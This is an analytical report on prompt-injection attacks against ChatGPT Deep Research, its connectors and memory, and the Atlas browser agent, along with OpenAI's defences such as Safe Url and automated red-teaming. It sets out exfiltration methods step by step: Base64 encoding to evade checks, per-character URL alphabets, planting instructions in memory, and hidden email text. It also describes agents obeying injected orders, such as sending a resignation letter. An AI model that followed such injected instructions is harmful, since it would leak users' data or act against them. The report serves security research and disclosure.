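His result qualifies the idea that read-only connectors have no outbound channel. When ChatGPT searches a Gmail account, the query goes to Google, where an outside attacker can't see it, but a search of a connector run by an attacker sends the query straight to the attacker. Whether a search can leak data therefore depends on who receives the query, and limiting the functions a connector may offer doesn't control that.

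This attack would be harder to carry out against ordinary users. Rehberger controlled both the tickets and the receiving server, whereas a real attacker would have to persuade the victim to install a hostile connector or take over one already in use. The same mechanism also shares data when there is no attack. OpenAI's documentation stated that ChatGPT could use information from connectors in its web searches, and Rehberger noted that those searches went to Bing and Shopify. He warned that ChatGPT could also send stored memories to connected tools. This sharing isn't theft, but it might surprise a user who linked a mailbox to get a summary.

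Rehberger reported no fix, and there was arguably nothing to fix, since OpenAI's documentation described the behaviour. He advised users not to combine sensitive sources with untrusted ones in the same research task. ChatGPT showed which tools it was calling and what it sent them, but a Deep Research task often runs for more than ten minutes, and few people would watch it throughout. Lockdown Mode later limited connectors for users who turn it on.

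### ShadowLeak and the view from outside

Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack that used an email to steal data from a linked Gmail account when the user asked Deep Research to look through the day's messages. The attacker no longer needed the victim to upload a file or install anything.

Radware set up a mailbox containing a realistic HR message with an employee's full name and address. The attacker's email, disguised as a note about a company restructuring, arrived in the same mailbox. It contained instructions for any assistant processing the mail to find the employee's details, encode them, and add them to a web address that supposedly belonged to a compliance service but led to a server the attacker controlled. The user then asked for a report on everything in the day's mail about a new employee process. Deep Research read both messages, opened the address and sent the details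 to the attacker without asking the user to confirm.

Radware needed several attempts to make the attack work. A plain request to send personal data to an outside address failed, as did one that presented the transfer as the user's own wish. When given a suspicious address, the agent searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers questioned the agent about its tools and learned that one could request a web address directly. At that time the agent also displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped them see where each attempt had failed.

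Naming that tool in the email worked some of the time. The researchers then told the agent to keep trying, with the excuse that the connection was unreliable. This worked more often, although the agent sometimes opened the address without the stolen data attached. Finally, they told the agent to convert the data to Base64, claiming this was a security measure. Base64 is a standard way of rewriting text as letters and digits, and anyone can reverse it. After that change, the attack succeeded every time in Radware's repeated tests. Radware's explanation is that the model converted the data first, so the software handling the request saw a harmless-looking string and no personal data.

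This is the process that Nasr and colleagues used to defeat published defences, done by hand. OpenAI's training stopped the crude attempts but not people who could observe each failure and try something else.

The route the data took out also affected whether a company could detect the theft. In Zenity's attack, the victim's own browser requested the image, so a company could in principle spot the request on its network or block it. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the company's web filter, laptop security software and browser settings could not catch it. Nothing appeared on the user's screen either. Radware also found no equivalent of url_safe for the addresses that Deep Research opened directly, so the attacker didn't need a reputable host.

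Radware reported testing only Gmail, but argued that the method would work with anything that feeds text to Deep Research, including calendar invitations, Teams messages and descriptions of code projects on GitHub. The claim is plausible because the model receives all of these as text.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that passes security reports to vendors, and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware and marked it as resolved on 3 September. SecurityWeek reported that Radware had confirmed the attack no longer worked but thought a fairly large threat surface remained.

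These dates overlap with the launch of ChatGPT agent on 17 July. heise online's *ShadowLeak* criticized OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for warning about this kind of attack at the launch without mentioning that the company already had a concrete report of one. Vendors normally don't disclose a flaw until they have fixed it, but people who connected Gmail to Deep Research that month were using a feature with an unfixed flaw that OpenAI had known about for weeks.

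### Whether the email worked every time or half the time

The following spring, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduced part of a hostile email that outside researchers had reported in 2025, and put its success rate in testing at 50%. The article's text does not name Radware, but the attack is the same one. The quoted passage matches the email in Radware's appendix, stopping just before the attacker's web address, and the user's request matches Radware's apart from a punctuation mark.

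Radware's 100% and OpenAI's 50% success rates could both be correct. Radware sent at least two versions of the attack and described the published email as one of several that worked. OpenAI may have tested a different version, or the same version after changing the model. Neither company gave the number of trials, and a 50% rate from ten attempts would be much less reliable than one from a thousand.

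Both figures also depend on the victim making a request that suits the attack. The test request told Deep Research to check every source that could supply information about a new employee process, and the hostile email offered one. A request to summarize the week's newsletters would have given the attacker a worse opportunity. Still, at a 50% success rate, an attacker who reached ten people with the right setup and a similar request could expect to steal data from about five of them.

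OpenAI concluded from the case that the more effective injections now resemble the manipulation that fraudsters use on people, whereas early ones could be as blunt as an order to AI systems inserted in a Wikipedia article. It argued that filters which sort incoming text into hostile and harmless usually miss such attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. The restructuring email supports this. Much of it reads like ordinary office mail, and removing invisible text, which Radware suggested as a partial defence, would not stop a version in plain black type.

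OpenAI argues that designers should limit the damage a deceived agent can do, as a shop limits the refunds a single employee may grant. It said an attack needs a "source", through which the attacker influences the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. This is similar to Willison's rule but leaves private data implicit. OpenAI's main limit on the sink in ChatGPT is Safe Url.

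### ZombieAgent spells the data out

Before that check took its later form, OpenAI tried a simpler rule that let ChatGPT open a web address only exactly as it found it, even if a user told it to add something. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes this rule as the response to attacks like ShadowLeak, in which the agent had to build the final address itself.

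Zvika Babo, who had worked on ShadowLeak, got around the rule by supplying all the addresses in advance. The hostile email contained one address for each letter, one for each digit and one for a space, all on the attacker's server. ChatGPT found the private text in the mailbox, converted it to lower case, and spelled it out by opening the addresses one after another. This didn't break the rule because ChatGPT never altered an address. The attacker read the stolen text from the order of the requests in the server's log.

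Requests may arrive out of order, so Radware added a position number to each address. One address then stood for "a" in the first position and another for "a" in the second. For a block of *b* characters, the attacker supplies 36*b* addresses, one for each of the 26 letters and 10 digits in each position. A block of ten needs 360.

The method is slow because each request picks one of 37 addresses (36 letters and digits plus the space) and so conveys only one character, or log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits. A forty-character password takes forty requests, while ShadowLeak needed one. Converting everything to lower case would also corrupt many passwords and API keys, though an attacker could solve that by adding 26 addresses for capitals. Names, street addresses and short messages would still be readable in lower case.

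OpenAI's rule depended on whether ChatGPT had changed an address, not on who had supplied it. Radware did not say whether software enforced the rule or OpenAI had trained the model to follow it, but this made no difference to the attack. Any choice an attacker can observe carries information, even if every option on the list looks harmless. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude in 2026 used the same idea.

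The victim only had to make an ordinary request involving Gmail, and ChatGPT would read the inbox, including the hostile message. As in ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers sent out the data. Radware also tried a version that used images in the victim's browser, but found it less reliable and easier to block.

### Persistence and spread

A theft by email ends when the conversation does. Babo wanted one that continued, and for that he used ChatGPT's memory.

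OpenAI had anticipated part of this. If ChatGPT had used a connector in a conversation, it could not use memory in the same conversation, which kept the contents of hostile emails out of memory. It also could not open an attacker's web address stored in memory, which stopped a planted memory from leaking data directly.

Babo found that the first restriction stopped ChatGPT from going from a connector to memory, but not from reading memory and then using a connector. Instructions in an uploaded file could also make ChatGPT change its memories. So the attacker shares a file, the victim gives it to ChatGPT once, and ChatGPT saves two instructions in memory. The first is to find the attacker's email by its subject line whenever the user sends a message, and to follow the instructions in it. The second is to save any sensitive information the user mentions. The web addresses stay in the email,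 so the ban on opening addresses from memory doesn't apply.

From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in new conversations. The attacker could presumably change the task by sending a new email with the same subject. In another Radware demonstration, altered memories of a user's medical history led ChatGPT to give dangerous advice. That attack sent no data out, so Willison's rule would not have flagged it, although Meta's version might have.

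Memory was on by default in ordinary ChatGPT, although OpenAI had switched it off in ChatGPT agent two months before Babo's report. Babo's work is good evidence that this caution was justified, and that two features are hard to separate by forbidding particular sequences. A ban on using memory and connectors in the same conversation, in either order, would have blocked this route but made the assistant less useful.

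Radware's method of spreading the attack was simpler. The hostile email has ChatGPT collect addresses from the victim's inbox and send them to the attacker's server through the same alphabet of links. The server then emails the same message to each address. Because the message doesn't come from the victim's account, the new targets receive it from a stranger, and a spam filter can catch it more easily.

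If such an attack collects 20 addresses from each victim, the number of victims rises only if more than one recipient in 20 has linked Gmail to ChatGPT and asks it to do something with the inbox that leads it to read the hostile message before a filter catches it. That may be unlikely among the general public but quite possible inside a company that has given ChatGPT to all its staff. Radware presented this spread as a technique and did not report letting it run through an organization.

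Babo reported the flaws on 26 September 2025 and three days later sent an improved version of the attack, which Radware recorded as succeeding 100% of the time. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September and forwarded it to OpenAI, then contacted OpenAI again in late October after Radware asked for news. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026 without describing the fix. A longer list of forbidden alterations would not have stopped the attack, because the attack altered nothing. OpenAI's later rule for web addresses works differently.

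Researchers have kept finding new attacks. *Sikkerhedshul i ChatGPT* (Allan, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company Check Point found and OpenAI had fixed by mid-September 2026. An attacker could plant a hidden instruction in a shared ChatGPT conversation. When someone opened the conversation and sent a normal message, ChatGPT answered it and also passed on information from the person's linked Gmail account. The only visible sign was a small label showing that ChatGPT had talked to Gmail, and ChatGPT had already read the mail by the time the label appeared. The hidden instruction came from outside the connected account, so even a mailbox containing only trusted mail would have been exposed.

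### Evidence of real theft

In all of these demonstrations, researchers targeted data that they had planted or that belonged to their own tests. There is much less evidence that criminals have done the same to ChatGPT users.

Google published the broadest search in April 2026. Its researchers scanned Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. They looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, had Google's Gemini model sort the results by intent, and checked what remained by hand. Most of what they found was harmless or commercial, such as pranks that changed an assistant's tone or hidden text promoting a business. A small number of pages made crude attempts to steal data. Google saw no significant use of the exfiltration methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

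They did find that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That increase is hard to interpret without the underlying counts, since a rise from 25 pages to 33 would also be 32%.

The scan covered only public web pages, so it could not have found a hostile email or a poisoned file in a shared drive, the entry points that Radware and Zenity used. It also started from familiar phrases, so it will find amateur attacks more easily than professional ones. ShadowLeak, for example, succeeded because it avoided sounding like an injection.

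Other reports from 2026 describe live attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers payloads that the security company Forcepoint collected from real websites in April. Several of them seemed fairly innocuous. In July, Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. That purpose is plainly criminal, but the target is money, which an agent with a wallet can lose without reading any private documents.

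Tools sold on criminal forums are the closest match to the connector attacks. *Notes from Underground*, published by the email security company Proofpoint in July 2026, describes tools that generate hostile emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with prices starting at about $150 a month. One hides text in emails by making it white on a white background, as researchers had predicted. Another produces a PDF that looks like a standard non-disclosure agreement but contains a hidden instruction to send out all spreadsheets. A common malware scanner did not flag the file, though Proofpoint doubted that an agent would act on text in that part of the PDF.

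The calendar tool is more worrying. Its invitations could appear in the victim's calendar without being accepted, and they contained hidden instructions for an agent to upload data to the attacker and then delete those instructions. A calendar is one of the first things people link to an assistant, and they may be less suspicious of it than of their mail.

Proofpoint described all of this as experimental and acknowledged that most reporting on prompt injection still came from research and speculation. It suggested that criminals have had little reason to switch to prompt injection because deceiving people directly still works so well. Underhill (November 2026) noted in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that Proofpoint had not established that the attacks were being widely exploited. Proofpoint's caution is more convincing because the company, like Zscaler and Forcepoint, sells protection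 against such threats and has a commercial reason to warn about them.

There is therefore good evidence that criminals are interested and are building tools, and fair evidence that people are already trying crude injections on the open web. None of these reports documents a theft from a ChatGPT user's linked account. This is some evidence against large-scale theft of mail, which usually leads to stolen accounts or blackmail that somebody eventually traces. It is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary break-ins, because an attack like ShadowLeak leaves no strange login for the victim to notice and no unusual traffic for the employer to examine, so both might blame a leaked password.

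OpenAI is in a much better position to know, since the requests leave from its own servers. In a March 2026 article, it wrote that most attacks it was aware of fail because the model refuses, and that Safe Url is meant to stop the rest. It didn't say how many attacks fell into either group, and its example was the email Radware had written.

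## ChatGPT Atlas, October 2025 to August 2026

ChatGPT Atlas was a web browser with ChatGPT built in. OpenAI released it for Mac on 21 October 2025, three months after ChatGPT agent, with an agent mode for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. Unlike the earlier agent, which used a browser on one of OpenAI's remote machines, the Atlas agent worked in the user's own browser, where the user was already signed in to accounts. A single request could therefore combine all three parts of the trifecta.

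### The agent in the user's own browser

To let ChatGPT agent handle a mailbox, a user had to link it through a connector or sign in to it on the remote machine. Atlas removed that step. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent worked in the current browsing session and could use any site where the user was signed in. Many people stay signed in to their mail, shops and employer's systems for weeks, so the agent had access to much of their private data. The release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* show that from January 2026 users could also import cookies from Chrome, which may have brought existing logins with them.

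Atlas also had an optional feature called browser memories, which let ChatGPT keep details of the sites a user visited. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy* gives the example of a note that the user regularly shops for speciality tea at two named sites. That is harmless, but OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), suggested asking ChatGPT to find all the job postings the user had looked at the previous week, which an employee might not want an employer to know about.

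Browsers normally stop code on one website from reading what another site shows the same user, so a person can safely keep a mailbox and a dubious forum open in neighbouring tabs. An agent acting as the user can, like the user, read both and copy text from one to the other. If the agent follows instructions on a hostile page, those instructions bypass a barrier that the page's code could not.

On the day Atlas launched, Willison (2025) described an attack that Brave, which makes a competing browser, had demonstrated on an AI browser called Fellou. The tester only asked Fellou to visit a page. Text on the page made the agent open Gmail, read the title of a recent email, and then visit an address on another server with the title added to the end. Brave did not test Atlas, but Atlas gave its agent the same kind of access.

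The agent also had more ways to send data out. In a signed-in browser, it could send email, post a comment, share a document with a stranger or fill in a form. Safe Url, OpenAI's check on the web addresses ChatGPT opened, did not cover text that the agent typed into a page.

The move from OpenAI's servers to the user's Mac helped defenders in one respect. In ShadowLeak, the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, where the victim's employer could not see it. A hostile request in Atlas would presumably have left from the Mac, so a company that inspected its own network traffic had some chance of spotting it.

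### The launch safeguards

OpenAI barred the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions, and accessing other apps or the computer's files. According to the release notes, the agent also could not use saved passwords or autofill data, or read or write ChatGPT's memories. OpenAI didn't explain how it enforced these limits, but most of them sound like deterministic controls. They meant that an attacker who took over the agent could not make it install malware or hand over the user's stored passwords.

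They did not protect a mailbox or a document in a signed-in tab. The limit on memories also did not cover browser memories, a separate feature that the agent could use if the user had switched it on.

The other safeguards depended heavily on the user's attention. OpenAI trained the agent to ask before many important actions, and the user could stop it or take control. On some sensitive sites, such as banks' sites, it was supposed to pause unless the user was watching. OpenAI's release notes told users to monitor the agent, but Sam Altman said of agent mode at the launch, "You can watch it or you don't have to", according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). Tangermann's *OpenAI’s New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks* mentions the agent taking ten minutes to put three items in an Amazon cart, and few people will watch for that long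 to catch one bad request.

Willison wrote on launch day that the main defence seemed to be the user's constant attention, and asked OpenAI for a proper explanation. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, gave one the next day in a post on X. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) goes through that post point by point.

Stuckey called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected adversaries to spend significant time and resources on it. OpenAI had tested the product with extensive attacks of its own, rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions, and added overlapping guardrails and systems to detect attacks. It also prioritized rapid response, so that it could identify and block an attack campaign soon after learning of it. Stuckey's long-term goal was for people to trust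 the agent with their browser as they would their most competent and security-aware colleague.

Willison replied that he would let a friend use his signed-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing his trust, and an AI system would not. He liked OpenAI's rapid response because the company can look for new attacks across all its users at once. But this protects people targeted later in a campaign and does little for the first victim. An attack written for one person may never have a second victim from whom OpenAI could learn.

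He was more doubtful about Watch Mode, which requires the user to keep a sensitive page in view. When he tried it on GitHub and on a bank's site, Atlas carried on after he switched to another application. This was a quick test, and Atlas may have checked only which tab was active, but a user working in another application isn't supervising the agent.

### What logged-out mode removed

Logged-out mode was the only part of Atlas designed to remove one of the trifecta's conditions, access to private data. In this mode, the agent did not use existing cookies and could not sign in to accounts without the user's specific approval. The table compares the private information available in each mode.

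| Source of private data | Logged-in mode | Logged-out mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sites where the user was signed in | Yes | No, unless the user approved a sign-in |
| Saved passwords, autofill data and ChatGPT memories | No | No |
| Browser memories | Yes, if switched on | Unclear |
| The text of the user's request | Yes | Yes |

Logged-out mode is the important protection here. If the browser sends no cookie, the mail site shows a login page, whatever hostile text the agent has read. This control is deterministic and much better than training the model to be suspicious. Willison called the mode very smart and said he already worked in much the same way, letting coding agents use a browser that had none of his logins.

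The agent could still have access to some private data in logged-out mode. The user's request might contain some, such as a medical condition in a search for nearby specialists. OpenAI described the mode in terms of cookies and accounts, so it is uncertain whether it also hid browser memories, which are separate from cookies. An agent running on the user's own machine might also have been able to open pages on a home or office network that require no login, although nobody seems to have reported this.

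The approval for signing in was a weaker point, because the software withheld cookies but the user decided whether to make an exception. A hostile page could lead the agent to report that the task required a login, and a user who wanted the task finished might well agree. Even so, this would have exposed only one account. For tasks that need an account, OpenAI later recommended starting logged out and signing in only to the sites involved. This works well for a shop but badly for a mailbox, which by itself combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

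The main weakness of logged-out mode was that users had to choose it, and many of the advertised uses of Atlas required logins. People who had installed Atlas for those uses had good reason to leave the mode off. The launch post suggested that ChatGPT could read a team's past documents, or order the ingredients for a dinner party to the user's house. A picture in the post showed it filling a shopping basket with a family's "usual" beach things, which it could hardly identify without the family's account.

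Stuckey advised using logged-in mode only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Willison objected that this leaves security decisions to users, which is unfair to almost all of them. The idea of a trusted site is also misleading. A user may have good reasons to trust Google or Amazon as companies, but strangers write much of the content on their sites, including shared documents and product reviews. The first demonstration against Atlas used such content on a trusted site.

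### The first demonstrations

On launch day, a researcher who goes by P1njc70r asked ChatGPT in Atlas about a Google Docs document that contained an instruction in barely legible grey type. ChatGPT printed the phrase specified in the instruction instead of a summary. Tangermann reported that The Register reproduced the result.

The Google Docs attack affected only a summary. It did not access private data or send anything out, but it showed that text in a page could still override the user's request, despite the training Stuckey described. Johann Rehberger, who had earlier leaked data through Deep Research's connectors, told The Register that OpenAI's controls made exploitation harder but that carefully written web content could still make Atlas print an attacker's text or use its tools. Of these, only tool use endangers the user's data, and the test did not include it.

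*Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes a clipboard attack from the same week. When the agent clicked a button on a malicious page, the button secretly replaced whatever was on the user's clipboard with a malicious link. If the user later pasted the link into the address bar, it could lead to a fake login page that collected passwords and one-time security codes.

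For the attack to steal data, the agent had to visit the hostile page and click the right button. The user then had to paste the link without noticing that it had changed, go to the fake site, and type in a password. That last step would be ordinary phishing, and the demonstration didn't go that far.

The attack did not require the agent to obey a hostile instruction. When the agent clicked the button, the page's own code changed the clipboard, and the model had no way to know what had been put there. Training a model to ignore injected text would not prevent this, and the rule against the agent running code did not prevent it either, because the code belonged to the page. According to OpenAI's release notes for 28 October 2025, a week after launch, agent tasks now used a clipboard separate from the user's. The notes don't mention the attack, but the change blocked it completely, whatever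 the model was tricked into clicking.

Other researchers looked for attacks that bypassed the agent's restrictions. Futurism reported that the security firm NeuralTrust had found a weakness in Atlas's combined address and search box. NeuralTrust warned that an attacker could use it to delete files from a signed-in user's Google Drive, which would do damage without stealing data. LayerX, also a security firm, reported that a hostile page could make a victim's browser send a request to ChatGPT, which would accept it because the victim's login went with it. According to ITPro's *Cyber researchers have already identified several big security vulnerabilities on OpenAI’s Atlas*, the request planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that would still be there the next time the victim used it. OpenAI had forbidden Atlas's agent to write memories, but this attack did not need the agent.

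### A demonstration that did steal credentials

LayerX later provided the missing demonstration. It presented an attack as a game to six AI browsers and assistants, including Atlas, and they copied a user's credentials and sent them to an attacker, according to The Hacker News' *New BioShocking Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Leaking User Credentials* (2026). The game was the untrusted content, the credentials were the private data, and the agent's own browsing was the exfiltration channel. None of the six flagged the theft as a violation of its rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*.

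LayerX reported the problem privately to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, and published its findings at the end of June 2026. OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas. According to LayerX, Anthropic's patch for its Claude browser extension failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the three smaller companies never replied. The data came from the researchers' own tests, and the findings are not evidence that criminals used the technique.

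LayerX also suggested that an agent should ask the user before it reads from a logged-in account. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* gives the example of a warning that the agent is about to copy data from the user's GitHub repository. Atlas mainly asked for confirmation later, before it made a purchase or sent an email. Asking before reading has the advantage that the user can judge the request without understanding every way data might leave. Someone who has asked for help with a recipe has no reason to approve a visit to GitHub. The question would be much less useful to someone who had asked for help with GitHub.

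### How OpenAI trained an attacker

OpenAI's largest published effort to defend Atlas was a program of automated attacks on it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes the program and announces that, after the program found a new class of attacks, all Atlas users received a newly trained agent model.

The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens whatever led to success.

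1. The attacker model proposes a hostile text, such as an email to plant in the user's inbox.
2. It sends the text to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent as if the agent had come across the text during a task.
3. The simulator returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker studies the trace, revises the text and runs the simulation again, several times over, before settling on a final attack.
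5. Training rewards the attacker according to its results, so that it becomes better at finding attacks.
6. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the best attacker it has, concentrating on attacks that still succeed, to teach the agent to ignore the hostile text and keep to the user's request.

The trace in the third step gives the attacker much more information than a pass-or-fail score. Suppose the agent reads a planted email, considers acting on it, and then decides that the request looks odd. The score would record only a failure, but the attacker can see from the trace that the email nearly worked and what made the agent suspicious.

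OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because serious attacks take many steps and the attacker may learn only at the end whether it succeeded. Earlier automated testing had mostly produced simple failures, such as making a model print a particular phrase or use one tool by mistake. The new attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

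The traces also help OpenAI improve its monitors and the model's safety instructions, and the company can feed attacks seen in the wild into the same process. The rapid response Stuckey described therefore goes beyond blocking known attack texts.

OpenAI's attacker is a much harder test than the fixed sets of attacks in the ChatGPT agent system card because it adapts, as the attackers used by Nasr and colleagues did. It also has better information than an outsider, because it could read all of the Atlas agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not disclose. Radware had seen only parts of Deep Research's reasoning.

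However, OpenAI did not publish its attacker's success rate before or after the retraining, so it is impossible to say how much safer Atlas became. The system card had given such figures for ChatGPT agent. The program also cannot reveal the attacks it fails to find. OpenAI argues that its attacker will improve as its models do, but outside attackers get better models too.

### The resignation letter

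OpenAI illustrated the method with an attack that the automated attacker had found. The attacker placed a malicious email in the user's inbox, telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as authoritative and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply.

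No private data reached the attacker or anyone else who should not have it. The agent met all three of Willison's conditions, since it had access to a private mailbox, had read a stranger's message and could send mail, but the attack needed only the stranger's message and the ability to send mail. Willison's rule is about data theft and does not describe this harm. Meta's version covers it better and would call for a person to approve the outgoing message.

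Atlas was supposed to ask for that approval, since OpenAI says in the same article that its agents are designed to ask before consequential actions such as sending an email. OpenAI does not explain why this didn't stop the letter. The simulation may have left out confirmations, or the agent may have failed to ask, since the model decides when to ask.

OpenAI's other advice would not have helped much either. It recommended logged-out mode for tasks that need no account, but this task needed the mailbox. It also repeated its earlier warning against broad requests about email, but a request for an out-of-office reply is already specific.

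### OpenAI's concession and the critics

In the same article OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It said the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees difficult, and that agent mode expands the "security threat surface", the range of things an attacker can try. It aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* noted that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had given a similar warning earlier that month.

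Stuckey had called the problem unsolved in October, which left open the possibility of a solution, but by December OpenAI no longer expected a complete one. The comparison with scams is only partly fair. People do still use email although some lose money to fraud, but a fraudster usually has to deceive each victim separately, whereas a text that deceives one copy of the Atlas agent has a good chance of deceiving others.

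Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, thought OpenAI was working on the wrong part of the problem. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that automated testing can catch obvious failures but does not "change the underlying dynamic". He argued that traditional browsers treat the web as untrusted by default, whereas browser agents let web content shape what they do. He doubted that such systems were worth the risk for everyday users until there were much clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they follow.

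Eriksen is right that retraining does not set such limits. The retrained agent still had the user's logins, read strangers' text and could send information out, so all three conditions remained as they had been in October. But his remark understates how much training can help. Anthropic's figures for its own models suggest the improvement can be large, though nobody outside OpenAI knew how large it was for Atlas.

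George Chalhoub of University College London worried that browser agents could extract emails and even all of a user's passwords. The email concern was reasonable, but he overstated the risk to passwords saved in Atlas, which OpenAI had blocked the agent from accessing. People also keep credentials in other places, though, as LayerX's result illustrates. Chalhoub told Nolan that most people who download these browsers don't understand what they are sharing, so they are not really opting in knowingly. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI Atlas browser comes with safety risks* (2025) warned that agent mode relied on awareness of tabs and browsing history, which also made it dangerously vulnerable.

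OpenAI continued to make the agent more capable. On 24 February 2026 it reported that it had reduced the agent's "laziness" on tedious jobs, such as going through hundreds of emails to extract action items. That task resembles the broad email request that OpenAI had warned against two months earlier, and any of those emails could contain a stranger's instructions to the agent.

### The shutdown

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August, less than ten months after its launch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser no longer receives updates. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, describes the closure as a consolidation of ChatGPT, Atlas and the coding tool Codex into one desktop app. OpenAI did not give security as the reason. James Sun of OpenAI said that the company had drawn on what it learned from the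 people who tried Atlas.

The agent's browsing moved to several places. The ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser that can visit sites, log in to accounts and download files. OpenAI barred the Atlas agent from downloading files at launch, but now promotes downloads as a feature of the desktop app. Agents can also work in ChatGPT Work's separate cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's servers. For people who prefer to stay in Chrome, OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* recommends a ChatGPT extension or sidebar.

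Some private data may have outlasted the browser. OpenAI warns former users that deleting their ChatGPT conversations does not delete Atlas's browser memories or cookies, and tells them not to assume that uninstalling Atlas will.

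## Checking web addresses before the agent opens them

Most of the published thefts from ChatGPT ended with a request for a web address that contained the stolen text. OpenAI's Safe Url software checks each address before ChatGPT opens it and blocks those that might contain a user's data. This narrows the outbound channel while still letting the agent browse.

### Partial checks from 2023 to 2025

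OpenAI did not add url_safe, the check that Zenity later bypassed, until December 2023. Johann Rehberger had reported the image version of the leak early that year, when OpenAI had no bug bounty program, and he recalls little interest there in fixing it, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. He told Microsoft about the same flaw in Bing Chat, and Microsoft fixed it in May 2023 by generally preventing the chat page from loading images. With url_safe, ChatGPT's interface instead checked with a server whether each image was safe. Willison, in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called the change good news but a bit weird, because OpenAI had not simply blocked images from outside sites.

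OpenAI did not explain how the server decided. Rehberger worked out part of the method by experiment, found ways to bypass the check, and noticed that the macOS and iOS apps lacked it.

Data could leak through web pages that ChatGPT opened itself, as well as through images. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) showed how to leak one character with each page request. ChatGPT would open only ten addresses per prompt, which limited the method to ten characters per prompt. The paper predicted a "cat and mouse game" for as long as ChatGPT could open arbitrary addresses that came with a user's prompt. The prediction held up, as Radware's ZombieAgent leaked private mail in much the same way more than a year later.

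### How Safe Url decides

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the current design. It is based on the idea that if an address already exists on the public web, independently of any user's conversation, it is unlikely to contain that user's secrets. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that explores the web and records the addresses of public pages, as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data. When ChatGPT is about to load a page or image on its own, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.

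If the address is there, ChatGPT loads it without asking. If it isn't, either ChatGPT has to try a different site or the user gets a warning that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. The warning shows the address, which the user can copy, open or ignore.

ShadowLeak would fail this test. Its final web address contained an employee's encoded name and street address, and no crawler could have recorded it before Deep Research put it together. Zenity's image would also fail because, although it was hosted on a reputable Microsoft storage service, nobody had ever published an address there ending in the victim's API keys.

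OpenAI considered using a list of trusted sites instead, but rejected it for two reasons. First, many legitimate sites have redirects, links that immediately send the visitor to another site, so an attacker can sometimes route a request through a trusted site to a hostile one. Redirects are much less useful against Safe Url because the whole address, including any part that names the final destination, must already be public, which leaves nowhere to put the user's data. Second, a strict list produces frequent false alarms, and people who see many of them learn to click through them.

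Lists of approved sites can also include unsafe ones. Willison describes how Google's coding tool Antigravity limited its browser to approved sites, but the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can set up a page and log every request to it.

A technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, accompanied OpenAI's post. Rehberger's account of the paper matches the post but adds one exception. As he understands it, ChatGPT has for a while treated an address that the user types into a message as safe for the rest of that chat. This is reasonable because people paste links they want opened, but they also paste whole prompts they found online, which may contain an attacker's addresses. The 2024 paper had suggested that ChatGPT refuse to open links whenever a prompt contains pasted text.

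OpenAI claims only one guarantee for these checks, that the agent will not quietly leak user-specific data through the address itself when it fetches something. It says that the page may still be untrustworthy and that the site may try to manipulate the reader. Rehberger points out that the design also makes no claim about prompt injection.

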